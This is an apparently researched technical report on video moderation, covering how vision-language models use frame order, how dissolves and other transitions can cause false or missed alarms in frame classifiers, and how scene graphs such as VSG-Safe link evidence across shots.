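A vision-language model usually starts from a few frames sampled from the video. A vision encoder turns the frames into tokens, a connecting layer converts the tokens into the format the language model accepts, and the language model receives them frame by frame together with a question. It can use the order of the frames because each token has a position in the sequence, and some systems also add timestamps.

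The order of events can be encoded in the tokens themselves or only in their arrangement. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares the two cases. SigLIP encodes one frame at a time, so reversing a video rearranges the tokens without changing them. V-JEPA, a video encoder from Meta, learns by predicting hidden regions of a video, and its tokens change when the video is reversed. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell forward from reversed videos using each encoder's output. The probe was right 65.3 percent of the time with SigLIP and 80.8 percent with V-JEPA, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model may therefore still be able to judge order with a frame-by-frame encoder, but it has to infer more of that order from the arrangement of the tokens.

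Rahman found that some models rely heavily on the frames' position numbers. When Molmo2, an open vision-language model, received a video's frames in reverse order but with their original position numbers, it reported the forward events almost as accurately as usual. Of the models compared, Molmo2 depended most on the numbers and Qwen3 least. A moderation service assigns these numbers itself, so the dependence is harmless as long as its software numbers the frames correctly.

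### Frames, order and events

A vendor may advertise that its model accepts hundreds of frames, but that claim is about memory and compute. It doesn't establish that the model's output depends on the order of those frames, let alone that the model gets the events right.

More frames can help one model much more than another. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score on 234 video tasks rose from 33.8 to 51.7 percent as the limit on frames increased to 500. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 30.3 to 36.3 percent, and was slightly higher at a lower limit than at 500. Even the larger gain could come from catching a brief, informative frame.

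Shuffling and reversing a video's frames both test whether a model is sensitive to their order. If its answers stay the same, the model isn't using order for that task. A changed answer is stronger evidence of sensitivity to order after reversal than after shuffling, because shuffling also adds flicker, which could affect the answer. If a video of a door opening is reversed, a model that follows the door's movement should change its answer from "opens" to "closes".

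A model can use the order of frames and still understand events poorly. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with downloadable weights on computer-generated clips of events such as colliding objects, flowing liquids and chess moves. Three of the models were also tested with shuffled frames, which lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for the two strongest, so those two did use order. But the best of the eleven answered only 55.6 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 28.1 percent for always giving the most common answer. None of the eleven could reliably detect a broken rule, such as an illegal chess move.

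Understanding an event also includes recognising when the frames don't show enough to tell what happened. In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which of two actions came first, and varied whether the frames showed the order. In one example, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in the early frames, and in the late frames the lamp is on and the notebook is open. The correct answer is "unclear" unless a frame in between shows one change without the other.

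MiniCPM-V4.7, an open model, correctly answered 93.9 percent of the questions where the frames established the order of events. When the frames didn't establish the order, it answered "unclear" only 21.6 percent of the time, although the instructions required that answer. A moderator that makes the same error might see two men standing, then one on the ground, and assume that one hit the other even though no frame shows it.

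### What one frame can answer

By 2022, researchers had found that many tests of video understanding hardly depended on time. Buch and colleagues built an "atemporal probe" to measure how well such tests could be answered from a single frame. The probe receives several frames in random order, without position encodings, and selects one. The answer must come from that frame's features, which a fixed image model produces.

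On MSR-VTT-MC, a multiple-choice test using short videos, the probe scored 93.2 percent when it could choose from 16 frames. The best full video model in the comparison scored 92.1 percent, and the probe's image model scored 84.8 percent with an unselected frame. Choosing the frame added 8.4 points, so a moderator that samples frames blindly shouldn't be expected to match the probe's result.

Results on NExT-QA, a set of questions meant to test time and causation, were more mixed. The probe scored 49.2 percent overall, close to the 50.4 percent of a model that also used motion features. The gap was wider on questions about time, where the probe scored 46.7 percent and the motion model 52.1 percent. Buch and colleagues then used the probe to pick out questions that seemed unanswerable from one frame. On this subset, the probe scored 20.2 percent, about the level of guessing, and the motion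 model scored 44.1 percent. The probe's low score is expected because its own failures helped define the subset, but the motion model's score shows that many of the questions could be answered with more of the video.

The same pattern appeared in training. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) trained a model on one random frame per video and combined its predictions from several frames at test time. The model matched or beat the best existing models on a range of datasets. The paper attributes this to "static appearance bias", meaning that most of the answers can be worked out from objects and scenery.

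These results left open whether the models couldn't represent order or merely hadn't needed to. In *Test of Time*, Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023) tested seven models on 180 pairs of captions and simple videos without scenery. The models had to choose between the right caption, such as "A red circle appears before a yellow circle", and one with the events swapped. They scored between 46.1 and 52.0 percent, where guessing gives 50. Six of them did well on a control task with a single event, so the artificial look of the videos doesn't explain their failure. The seventh, CLIP4Clip, failed the control too, so its result is weak evidence about order.

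### The X-CLIP test

A provider might use X-CLIP's video-text scores to judge whole clips instead of stills. To test whether those scores depend on frame order, Cao, Guo and colleagues took 168 real clips from six high-motion classes in UCF101, a collection of human action videos, and shuffled each clip eight times. Shuffling barely changed the average similarity between video and text, which was 0.2429 in the correct order and 0.2430 after shuffling, a difference of about 0.00004 before rounding.

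X-CLIP's scores for ordered and shuffled clips differed by a statistically detectable amount, so the model does respond slightly to frame order, but the difference is negligible for moderation. Using the score to separate ordered clips from shuffled ones gave an AUC of 0.499, which is no better than chance, so no threshold on the score would work.

This is good evidence about X-CLIP's similarity score on these clips, but shuffling should change the score little on this task, because a shuffled video of someone diving still matches the word "diving". Buch and colleagues point out that in many older action datasets a swimming pool was enough to identify a dive. A harder test would compare one door video with the texts "opens a door" and "closes a door", then reverse the video and compare again. The X-CLIP result doesn't show how the model would perform on that test, and it doesn't apply to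 today's large vision-language models.

### Order that reaches the model and goes unused

*ArrowGEV* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find when an event, such as "opening a door", occurred in a video. In the reversed video, the door closes, so the event is no longer there, but the model still tended to mark the corresponding stretch. It had apparently matched the person and the door without checking the direction of movement.

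Models can also neglect frame order in emotion recognition. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames slightly improved Qwen2.5-VL's score on one dataset, from 0.2449 to 0.2506 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling greatly lowered the scores of video models without a language component, so the order contained useful information, at least for a model trained to use it.

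Kim and colleagues traced information about speed through a vision-language model, using 540 questions about which of two stretches of video ran faster, or whether they ran at the same speed. A linear probe got 86.7 percent right from V-JEPA's output and 83.5 percent after the layer connecting V-JEPA to the language model, so the information reached the language model almost intact. The complete model, trained on ordinary captions and questions, didn't use that information in its answers. It got only 33.7 percent right, about what guessing would give, and gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed version 89 percent of the time.

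High scores on shuffled video are weaker evidence that a model ignores the order of frames. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 51 benchmarks with two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. After shuffling, the models kept a median of 96 percent of their normal accuracy. But a model that fully understands order would also keep its score if the questions didn't require it, so the high median mostly points to a weakness in the benchmarks. Some benchmarks did require order. Shuffling removed at least a quarter of the accuracy on six of seven benchmarks that claimed to test time and had held up against the team's simpler shortcuts.

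A model can also use background knowledge to work out the order of events without relying on the order of the frames. *What Happens When* (2025) reports strong results for LLaVA-OneVision on shuffled frames, and suggests that the model infers the story from what usually happens. Given a picture of chopped onions and one of fried onions, a model can guess which came first without using their positions. This is risky for a moderator because harmful events may not follow the usual sequence.

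### Recent scores on temporal order

The strongest current models do much better than these older results suggest. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, when the frames established the order, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 97.7 percent of the questions correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 96.8 percent, and the best open model, Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning, answered 95.0 percent. When the frames left the order open, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly said "unclear" 96.9 percent of the time and Qwen3.8-27B did so 83.3 percent of the time. Two people labelling independently agreed completely on 125 of 128 sets of frames, which gives a rough measure of how clear-cut the task is.

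*CodingVBench* (2026) includes ten pairs of videos, each made up of an original and its reversed version, and a judge has to accept the original and reject the reversed one. Given only the middle frame, GPT-6.1 Sol got none of the pairs right. No model could, since the middle frame is the same in both directions. Given eight frames, GPT-6.1 Sol got all ten pairs right. Ten pairs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 75 percent would get them all right about one time in 18. Still, the result shows that this model can detect reversal from a few well-spaced frames.

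Faster or subtler events remain harder. *VideoACE* (2026) tests actions that need a high frame rate. Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 84.1 percent of its 227 questions about order in a single pass, and 91.6 percent in an agentic setup. *TempCloze* (2026) asks models to identify the missing middle of a video. On its strictest score, which requires success on three aspects of the task at once, the best model reached 70.81 percent and people reached 92.00 percent.

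*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of videos with nearly the same objects and background but different timing, such as a person shaking a cup and a person holding it still. To get a pair right, a model must correctly answer two questions about each video. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models at 48.2 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for people and 6.3 percent for guessing. That result dates from February, before the release of the Gemini 4 and GPT-6 models, so it may not reflect what current models can do.

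| Test | Best model | Model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two actions, Feng and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | – |
| Reversed pairs, *CodingVBench* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | – |
| Order in fast action, *VideoACE* | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.6 | – |
| Missing middle, *TempCloze* | Best tested | 70.81 | 92.00 |
| Paired videos, Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 98.2 |

The rows differ too much in difficulty and scoring to form a ranking. People also make mistakes about time, more often on some clips than others. In the human study in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten participants judged whether three-second videos ran forwards or backwards. They were wrong on 9 percent of the forward videos and 39 percent of the reversed ones. Back-and-forth movements were especially hard, presumably because they look much the same in both directions.

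These tests suggest that a top model can now put clearly visible events in order, which removes one obstacle to moderating video, but none of them measures moderation itself. A moderator built on a smaller or older model may still have the weaknesses described above.

### Why training can teach a model to ignore order

Many video models learn by matching videos to captions. For each video, the training process raises the score of the right caption and lowers the scores of wrong ones, called negatives. With a single negative, the quantity to minimise, or loss, is

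**loss = log(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊))**

Here s₊ is the score of the right caption and s₋ is the score of the wrong one. Suppose the video shows someone opening a door, and the wrong caption is about a dog on a beach. A model that detects only the door might give the right caption 5 and the wrong one 0. The loss is then only 0.007, so learning which way the door moves could barely reduce it further.

If the negative caption is instead "closes a door", a door detector gives both captions a score of 5, and the loss is 0.69. Making the detector stronger doesn't lower the loss, because both scores rise together. Only information about order can lower it. For example, if the direction of movement adds 1 to the right caption's score and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's, the loss falls to 0.13.

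Training on questions and answers can also teach a video model to ignore change over time when one frame is enough to answer the questions. Kim and colleagues observe that a caption or question mentions only a few attributes of a clip, so a model can learn to look for those attributes and ignore how the clip changes. More training data of the same kind won't correct this.

Bagad and colleagues used reordered negatives to correct a video model's failure to recognize the order of events. They joined two segments from the same recording, wrote a caption stating which came first, and created wrong pairs by swapping the order in either the video or the caption. They then briefly trained VideoCLIP, one of the models that had failed their test, on these examples. On the ActivityNet dataset, its accuracy at choosing the caption with the right order rose from 49.6 to 85.7 percent, compared with only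 59.7 percent when it trained on the joined segments without the swapped negatives. On another dataset, Charades, most of the improvement came without the swaps, which raised accuracy only from 73.5 to 77.0 percent. VideoCLIP was evidently able to represent order, but its original training hadn't made it do so.

Newer methods apply the idea to vision-language models. Kim and colleagues show a model a video of someone opening a rice cooker, forwards and backwards, and require opposite answers to the same question. They also change playback speed, mirror the picture and rearrange events. These examples made up about 6 percent of the training data. The model trained with them scored 92.8 percent on the 540 speed questions, compared with 33.7 percent for the ordinary V-JEPA model. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Xue, Luo and Grauman instead reward a model for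 interpreting a video and its reversal differently.

Shuffling the frames of test videos shows whether training has taught a model to use their order. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing frames lowered the original models' accuracy on a motion benchmark by about 9 points. After the models were trained on questions that depend on frame order, the same changes lowered their accuracy by 24 to 30 points, almost to the level of the original models. Almost all of the improvement from training therefore came from using frame order.

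Badly made negative examples can give a model a new shortcut. Randomly shuffled frames flicker, and a model might learn to reject flicker without learning which event comes first. Swapping whole segments avoids most of the flicker because the motion within each segment stays smooth. Making reversed clips the correct answer as often as forward ones also helps, because whether a clip looks reversed then doesn't predict the answer.

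The vision encoder limits what the training can achieve. When Kim and colleagues used SigLIP with the same additional examples, accuracy on the speed questions reached only 55.7 percent by the end of training, compared with 98.7 percent for V-JEPA. Training a model to learn order can also make it worse at other tasks. After Bagad and colleagues trained VideoCLIP this way on ActivityNet, it ranked the right video first in 13.8 percent of searches on a benchmark that hardly requires order, compared with 15.7 percent after ordinary training on the same dataset. A provider that trains a moderator to learn order should check that it still detects nudity and gore as reliably as before.

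## Cuts, dissolves and blended frames

The person on the bridge and the opening door each fit into one shot, an unbroken run of frames that appears to come from one camera. Many videos join several shots, and the joins can cause other errors. During a gradual transition, some frames mix two shots and show neither accurately. A moderator that scores frames one at a time judges these blended frames as if they were ordinary pictures.

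### Types of transition

In a cut, one shot replaces another between two neighbouring frames. Other transitions take longer. In *Detection and Classification of Shot Transitions*, Porter, Mirmehdi and Thomas define a fade as a shot that gradually appears from, or disappears into, a constant image, such as a black screen. In a dissolve, the first shot fades out while the second fades in. In a wipe, a boundary moves across the picture and uncovers the new shot behind it. In a morph, the shapes in one picture change into the shapes in another, as when one face turns into another.

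| Transition | What a frame in the middle shows |
|---|---|
| Cut | There is no middle frame |
| Fade | A dim version of one shot |
| Dissolve | Both shots on top of each other, at part strength |
| Wipe | Part of each shot, at full strength |
| Morph | A shape between the two, which may resemble neither |

Editing programs already offered more than 100 kinds of transition in the 1990s. But cuts, fades and dissolves made up 99 percent of edits, according to Lienhart's *Comparison of Automatic Shot Boundary Detection Algorithms* (1999).

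A dissolve is a weighted average. Write A(t) for the frame of the outgoing shot at time t and B(t) for the frame of the incoming shot. The video then shows

**F(t) = (1 − a(t))A(t) + a(t)B(t)**

The weight a(t) rises from 0 at the start of the dissolve to 1 at the end, often at a steady rate. The formula applies to every pixel. At a steady rate, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the outgoing shot and 40 in the incoming one has a brightness of 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160 a quarter of the way through and 120 halfway through.

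The same formula covers most of the other transitions. If B is a black screen, the result is a fade to black. If a jumps from 0 to 1 between two frames, the result is a cut. In a wipe, a is 1 on one side of the moving boundary and 0 on the other, so each pixel comes unchanged from one of the two shots. A wipe therefore keeps clear regions of both shots in the same frame, as *Beyond Coherence* (2026) notes.

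A dissolve visibly loses contrast and sharpness, and Lienhart observes that the loss is generally greatest in the middle. Suppose an edge in the outgoing shot separates pixel values of 200 and 40, and the incoming shot is plain grey there. The difference across the edge is 160 before the dissolve and 80 halfway through. The outlines of both shots remain, but they are fainter and overlap.

In a morph, a video generator draws each in-between frame itself rather than blending two source shots. If a prompt asks for a hand that turns into a bird, the middle frames may show a growth of skin and feathers that is neither hand nor bird. A viewer may find such a frame disturbing, and a moderator may be right to block it. In a dissolve, by contrast, the viewer usually recognises one ordinary picture fading into another.

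Generators often produce hard cuts when asked for gradual transitions. *MSBench* (2026) gave 14 systems scripts that specified every shot and transition. When a script called for a dissolve, the systems produced one 28.5 percent of the time and a hard cut 45.9 percent of the time. Kling 3.0, a commercial generator, turned more than 90 percent of the requested gradual transitions into cuts. Blended frames may therefore be less common in generated clips than in edited film, but they can also appear unrequested. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *TransVLM* that generators produce unintended transitions if the transitions in their training data are badly labelled.

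### How a blend could cause a false alarm

A dissolve can combine harmless shots into a frame that looks harmful. Skin from a close-up of a face may overlap a clothed dancer in the next shot, making the dancer look naked. The red light of a sunset may fall across a face and look like blood. A kitchen knife on a chopping board may appear to be in a person's raised hand in the next shot.

Such blends may cause many false alarms in safety classifiers, but the evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. OpenAI reported Sora 2's error rates by category of harm, so they don't show how many of the false alarms came from transitions. Chen and colleagues describe transition frames as contamination that harms other video tasks, such as search and action recognition. *CineTrans* (2025), which presents a video generator, filtered likely transition frames out of its training data. Both papers concern other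 tasks, so they don't establish an error rate for moderation.

The mathematics does show that two harmless frames can produce a blend with a high score. If a classifier's score were a simple weighted sum of pixel values, the score of a blend would be

**s(F) = (1 − a)s(A) + a s(B)**

Image classifiers are neural networks whose scores can depend on combinations of features, so a blend of two harmless frames may score higher than either frame alone. If the blend's score were simply a weighted average of the two original scores, it could never exceed the higher one, and a blend of two harmless frames would always pass.

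A hypothetical classifier measures two features from 0 to 1, the amount of bare skin and the clarity of a full human figure. Its score is the square root of their product. A close-up of a cheek has values of 1 and 0, so it scores 0. A dancer in a costume that covers the whole body has values of 0 and 1, and also scores 0. If both features are at 0.5 halfway through a dissolve between these two shots, the blended frame scores 0.5, above the threshold of 0.45 used in the earlier examples.

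Blending can also lower a score. An open wound at half strength has less contrast, and the classifier may no longer recognize it, so a dissolve could hide harm as well as falsely suggest it. Lienhart notes that rapid motion blurs edges and so affects his measure of contrast much as a dissolve does. Motion blur within a single shot might therefore also cause a classifier to misjudge a harmless scene.

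Longer transitions create more chances for error. A one-second dolve at 24 frames per second contains about 24 blended frames. A moderator that inspects every twelfth frame, as the first Sora's did, checks about two of them. A moderator that inspects eight evenly spaced frames in a 97-frame clip also checks about two. NVIDIA's guardrail inspects every frame, so it scores all 24.

If a(t) rises steadily, the most confusing frames are in the middle half of the dissolve, where each shot makes up at least a quarter of the mixture. About 12 frames are this strongly blended, so a moderator that inspects every twelfth frame will inspect one of them. If that frame gets a high score, the any-frame rule blocks the clip.

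Many transitions are shorter than a second, but some are much longer. In *Gradual Transition Detection in Historic Film Material*, Seidl, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2011) compared footage from TRECVid, a benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a silent film from 1924. Gradual transitions averaged 11.8 frames in the TRECVid footage and 30.7 in the film. The longest in the film lasted 134 frames, or more than seven seconds at the film's 18 frames per second.

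### Finding the transitions

A moderator has to find blended frames before it can treat them differently. Shot boundary detection is the task of locating where one shot changes to the next. Archives use it to index footage, and developers of video generators use it to split training videos into single shots.

The simplest detectors compare each frame with the one before and report a boundary when the difference exceeds a threshold. This works well for cuts. If a pixel's brightness is 200 in one shot and 80 in the next, a cut changes it by 120 in one step, while a dissolve over 24 steps changes it by only 5 per step. A slow camera movement or a person walking past can easily change it by more than that. Porter and colleagues point out that a threshold low enough to catch dissolves would also produce many false detections. Comparing frames that are farther apart helps, but not always: *Ridiculously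 Fast Shot Boundary Detection with Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows a dissolve whose frames look very similar even half a second apart.

Lienhart found that the detectors of the 1990s located cuts and fades reliably, but their false detections of dissolves ranged from half to more than four times the number of real dissolves. Porter and colleagues did better in 2001 by tracking small blocks of the picture from frame to frame. In ten film trailers, their method found 410 of 450 cuts, with 48 false detections, and 99 of 114 dissolves, with 63 false detections.

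Seidl and colleagues report that researchers considered cut detection solved from 2005 and the detection of gradual transitions from 2008. Seidl's group disagreed about gradual transitions in historic film, which flickers, shakes and has scratches. More recent work has reopened the question for modern online video too.

Souček and Lokoč (2020), in *TransNet V2*, built a detector that many later projects adopted. It uses 3D convolutions on stretches of 100 frames, each reduced to 48 by 27 pixels. In training, 85 percent of the transitions were artificial ones that the researchers made by joining unrelated shots, including dissolves of 2 to 30 frames. They measured its accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall, here counted over transitions instead of clips:

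**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

TransNet V2 scored 96.2 percent on BBC nature documentaries but only 77.9 percent on ClipShots, a large and varied collection of online videos. In a manual check of 200 videos for *CineTrans*, TransNet V2 divided the shots correctly 87.0 percent of the time, and PySceneDetect, a simpler tool, did so 65.5 percent of the time.

For its usual output, TransNet V2 learns to mark only the middle frame of a transition, however long the transition is. That is enough to count shots, but a moderator also needs to know where the blending starts and ends.

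TransVLM, a vision-language model by researchers at the University of Melbourne, the video company HeyGen and Nanyang Technological University, reports when each transition starts and ends. It receives optical flow along with the ordinary frames. On public test videos, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 76.2 percent and a recall of 80.6 percent, for an F1 of 78.3 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for TransNet V2. About 80 percent of the transitions in the public data were cuts, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well either model detects dissolves.

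The score also counts a transition as found if the predicted stretch overlaps the real one at all. When the team counted individual frames, F1 fell to 56.8 percent. Only 57.4 percent of the frames that TransVLM marked belonged to a transition, and it marked 56.2 percent of all transition frames. On artificial transitions, which are mostly gradual, its frame-level F1 was 93.8 percent, but those videos came from the same software as most of the training data. A version trained only on artificial transitions scored 41.6 percent on the public videos, even by the more lenient overlap measure.

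In *OmniShotCut*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors locate the full length of a transition. The score is the overlap between the predicted and real stretches, divided by the total length the two cover. For example, if a detector marks the right length for a 24-frame dissolve but starts five frames late, the overlap is 19 frames and the total is 29, so the score is 0.66. OmniShotCut averaged 0.63, while older detectors scored between 0.18 and 0.25.

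Wang, Xu and colleagues found that human annotators also struggle to mark the exact start and end of a dissolve, because the first and last changes are so faint. This matters less for moderation, where a moderator mainly needs to find the heavily blended frames in the middle. In the first blended frame of a one-second dissolve, the incoming shot contributes only about 4 percent of the picture, so a classifier will probably score the frame much like the outgoing shot.

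Whichever of these detectors a service chose, it would still miss some dissolves and mistake some ordinary footage for them.

### Skipping or discounting blended frames

The easiest remedy is not to check transition frames. This prevents false alarms from any dissolve the detector finds, but it leaves those frames unexamined. If the detector mistakes a violent struggle with fast camera movement for a transition, the moderator does not check the struggle. Someone who knew the rule could also place harmful material inside a long dissolve. Lienhart mentions commercials and music videos in which dissolves follow each other quickly, where the moderator might skip much of the footage.

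Lowering the weight of transition frames is a milder version of the same idea. Suppose the moderator halves the scores of these frames and keeps the threshold at 0.45. A harmless blend that scores 0.60 now counts as 0.30 and passes, but a frame of real gore that scores 0.85 counts as 0.425 and also passes. Halving the scores has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.90 for those frames, with the usual tradeoff of fewer false alarms but more missed harm.

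A moderator could instead judge the two shots separately, using the last clear frame of the outgoing shot and the first clear frame of the incoming one. In the example of the cheek and the dancer, both frames score 0 and the clip passes. This works well if the transition contains nothing beyond what those two shots show. It fails if something happens during the dissolve, such as an explosion that is over before the new shot is fully visible. It also fails for a morph, because the clear frames at either end don't show the shapes in between. And it misses harm that comes from pairing the two pictures, as with the portraits and vermin described earlier.

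### Why persistence is not enough

Another option is a persistence rule of length m, under which the moderator blocks a clip only when m inspected frames in a row score above the threshold. Setting m to 1 gives the any-frame rule. A larger m prevents false alarms from isolated errors, including a single misread blended frame.

Requiring several high scores in a row can miss harmful footage that is as short as a transition. Suppose the moderator inspects every twelfth frame of a 24-frame-per-second video and blocks it only after m = 3 high scores in a row. A 24-frame dissolve contains only two inspected frames, so it can never cause a block, but neither can a one-second shot of an execution. If the service lowers m to 2, the moderator can catch the execution, but it will also block the dissolve if both blended frames score high.

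Inspecting every frame doesn't solve this. The moderator would need m to be at least 25 to ignore every 24-frame dissolve, but they would then also miss every harmful passage of 24 frames or fewer. A persistence rule uses only how long a run of high scores lasts, so it can't distinguish a harmful flash from a harmless blend of the same length.

Shot boundary detectors use persistence for a different purpose, to avoid mistaking brief disturbances for shot changes. *PERSIST* (Lin, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to report a boundary only if the video settles into a new state after a sudden change. After a camera flash, the picture soon looks as it did before, so the detector should report nothing. On a test with flashes, text overlays and film damage, PERSIST made 723 false detections, compared with 1,459 for TransNet V2 at equal recall. The pipeline for *LynnReal-Omni* (2026),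 a video generator, likewise rejects a possible boundary if a flash, camera shake or passing object explains the change.

Ignoring brief events is right for finding shots, because a flash doesn't start a new shot. A moderator that followed the same rule would miss brief inserts it needs to catch, such as half a second of gore in a cookery video. It can still compare the frames before and after a suspicious burst, but it should draw the opposite conclusion. If the same shot continues on both sides, the burst isn't a dissolve between two shots, so the moderator has no reason to excuse it.

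### Checking whether a frame is really a blend

The dissolve formula suggests a more selective remedy. Take the last clear frame A, the first clear frame B and a suspicious frame F between them. The moderator looks for the weight a that best reproduces F as a mixture of A and B, and measures what is left over:

**R = F − [(1 − a)A + aB]**

If R is close to zero across the picture, the suspicious frame contains little that its neighbours don't, and the moderator can judge the neighbours instead. If R is large, the moderator keeps the frame's own score.

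For example, suppose one pixel has a brightness of 200 in A and 40 in B, and another has 60 in A and 180 in B. Halfway through a dissolve, both should be 120. If the first pixel is 120 in the suspicious frame but the second is 20, no single weight produces both values, so the frame probably contains something else. Dissolve detectors already use a similar comparison. Seidl and colleagues describe a 2007 method by Kawai and colleagues that compares a suspected dissolve with an ideal one, where the error should be small if the dissolve is real.

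This check handles a harmful flash better than a persistence rule, because an inserted image leaves a large remainder however short it is. It would also detect an explosion in the middle of a dissolve. Its main weakness is movement. People and cameras keep moving during a dissolve, so the clear frames at the ends don't exactly match the pictures being blended. This makes the remainder larger, and the moderator may keep a false alarm. A more serious error would be to miss a small or faint harmful detail, which may hardly change the remainder. Morphs will usually fail the check, as they should, because their middle frames contain new shapes that the moderator needs to judge.

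A vision-language model could make the same distinction without an explicit formula if it receives several frames from around the transition, in order. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-32B found artificial transitions with an F1 of 73.5 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for AutoShot, a specialised boundary detector. The general models did worse on cuts, partly because they received only five frames per second. After recognising a dissolve, a model must still decide whether anything in it is harmful.

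Service providers could also train the frame classifier on blends of harmless shots, labelled as safe. These examples are easy to make with the dissolve formula, but training on them may not help as much with real videos. Lin and colleagues gave an ordinary boundary detector extra training on artificial flashes and similar events. Its false detections fell by 32 percent on test clips made with the same software, but by only 8 percent on natural footage. A safety classifier might likewise learn to recognise one program's dissolves, so testers would need real edited transitions as well as composited ones.

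## Connecting evidence across separate shots

A moderator that handles transitions correctly must still combine information from the shots they connect. Suppose a video shows a person holding a knife, then the knife alone, then a second person recoiling with their arms raised. The two people never share a frame, so no frame shows the threat. The first shot could come from a cookery lesson and the last from a surprise party, but a viewer who sees all three understands that one person is threatening the other. *VSG-Safe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene to explain why moderators miss some harmful videos.

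The threat depends less on the order of the shots than on the links between them. If the shot of the person recoiling came before the shot of the knife, most viewers would probably still see a threat. To block the video for the right reason, a moderator has to work out that one person has the knife and another is afraid of it.

### Three shot modes

Zhang and colleagues sort videos into three "shot modes" by where the evidence lies. In a camera shot, a single frame contains all the evidence, such as one person aiming a gun at another. ("Single-frame clip" is a clearer name, since a shot can run for many frames.) In a continuous take, the evidence is spread over neighbouring frames. The knife scene is a continuous take if the camera moves from the first person to the knife to the second person without a cut.

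In a discontinuous take, unrelated material interrupts the scene, such as a few seconds of sunflowers between the knife and the recoil. Such material made up about 15 percent of the frames in the team's own interrupted videos.

A frame classifier can handle clips that can be judged from a single frame, and a model that compares nearby frames can handle many continuous takes. Clips that cut away between related shots are harder. For example, if a knife appears in one shot and a second person appears only in a later one, the model has to retain information about the knife until then.

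### Building a scene graph

A scene graph is a list of the people and objects in a scene, with their attributes and the relations between them. VSG-Safe builds one for the whole video instead of one per frame. After frame t, the graph contains two kinds of entry:

**Gₜ = { (vᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ) } together with { (vᵢ, rᵢⱼ, vⱼ) }**

Here vᵢ is the identity number of an entity, cᵢ is its category, aᵢ is its set of attributes, and rᵢⱼ is the relation of entity i to entity j. For the knife scene, the graph might grow like this:

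| What the video shows | New entities | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a knife | Person 1, knife | Person 1 holds knife |
| The knife alone | None | None |
| Someone recoiling | Person 2, frightened | Knife points at person 2; person 1 threatens person 2 |

The last two relations connect things that never appear together. Person 1 holds the knife and the knife points at person 2, so person 1 threatens person 2. Zhang and colleagues call this threat an implicit relationship because it follows from other relationships. A punch is an explicit relationship because it is visible as it happens.

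To build the graph, VSG-Safe first outlines every person and object in each frame, then compares each one with those it has already tracked. If the similarity to a tracked entity passes a threshold, VSG-Safe reuses that entity's identity number. Otherwise, it assigns a new one.

The team adapted this step from PVSG, an earlier scene-graph system, and retrained it because PVSG made two mistakes that would make the graph of the knife scene wrong. It could merge two people into one if they never shared a frame, and it could give someone a new number when they reappeared. With the first mistake, the same person would hold the knife and then look frightened, so the graph would not show one person threatening another.

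Next, VSG-Safe attaches attributes to entities using BLIP, a vision-language model the team fine-tuned for this purpose. BLIP receives the frame and the outline of one entity, then describes that entity. The outline helps the model attach "bloody" or "nude" to the right person.

The system then infers relations from its record of how each entity's position, shape and size change through the video. A small network compares these records in pairs and keeps the pairs likely to be related. It compares whole records, so it can pair a knife with a person who appears several seconds later. It can also pair a person with themselves, so the graph can represent self-harm. A transformer with position encodings for frame order then predicts a relation, such as "hold" or "aim", for each remaining pair.

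As the video continues, VSG-Safe keeps the graph's existing entries, updates those that have changed and adds new ones. It may add an entry for the sunflowers, but the knife's entry remains.

Finally, a graph neural network classifies the graph as harmful or harmless. In this kind of network, each entity's features are repeatedly mixed with those of the entities it is connected to, so information about the knife reaches both people. VSG-Safe uses two such networks, which it calls channels. The attribute channel receives categories, attributes and unlabelled connections, which suits nudity and gore. The relation channel receives categories, identity numbers and labelled relations, which suits threats and assaults. A third, small network chooses a weight g between 0 and 1 for each feature and combines the channels:

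**x = g · x(relation) + (1 − g) · x(attribute)**

If a feature is 0.9 in the relation channel and 0.1 in the attribute channel, and g is 0.8, the combined value is 0.74.

### Results by shot mode

Zhang and colleagues built a set of 340 videos covering seven kinds of harm and all three shot modes. They first ran four existing detectors on it. MHSC is an image classifier, NSFWJS is an open-source tool for detecting pornography, Cloud Infinite is a commercial service from Tencent, and Qwen-VL is a general vision-language model, tested in its August 2025 version.

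| Detector | Single-frame (%) | Continuous (%) | Interrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHSC | 89.5 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| NSFWJS | 59.9 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| Cloud Infinite | 86.3 | 59.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 98.0 | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| Average of the four | 83.4 | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| VSG-Safe | 100 | 98.0 | 95.0 |

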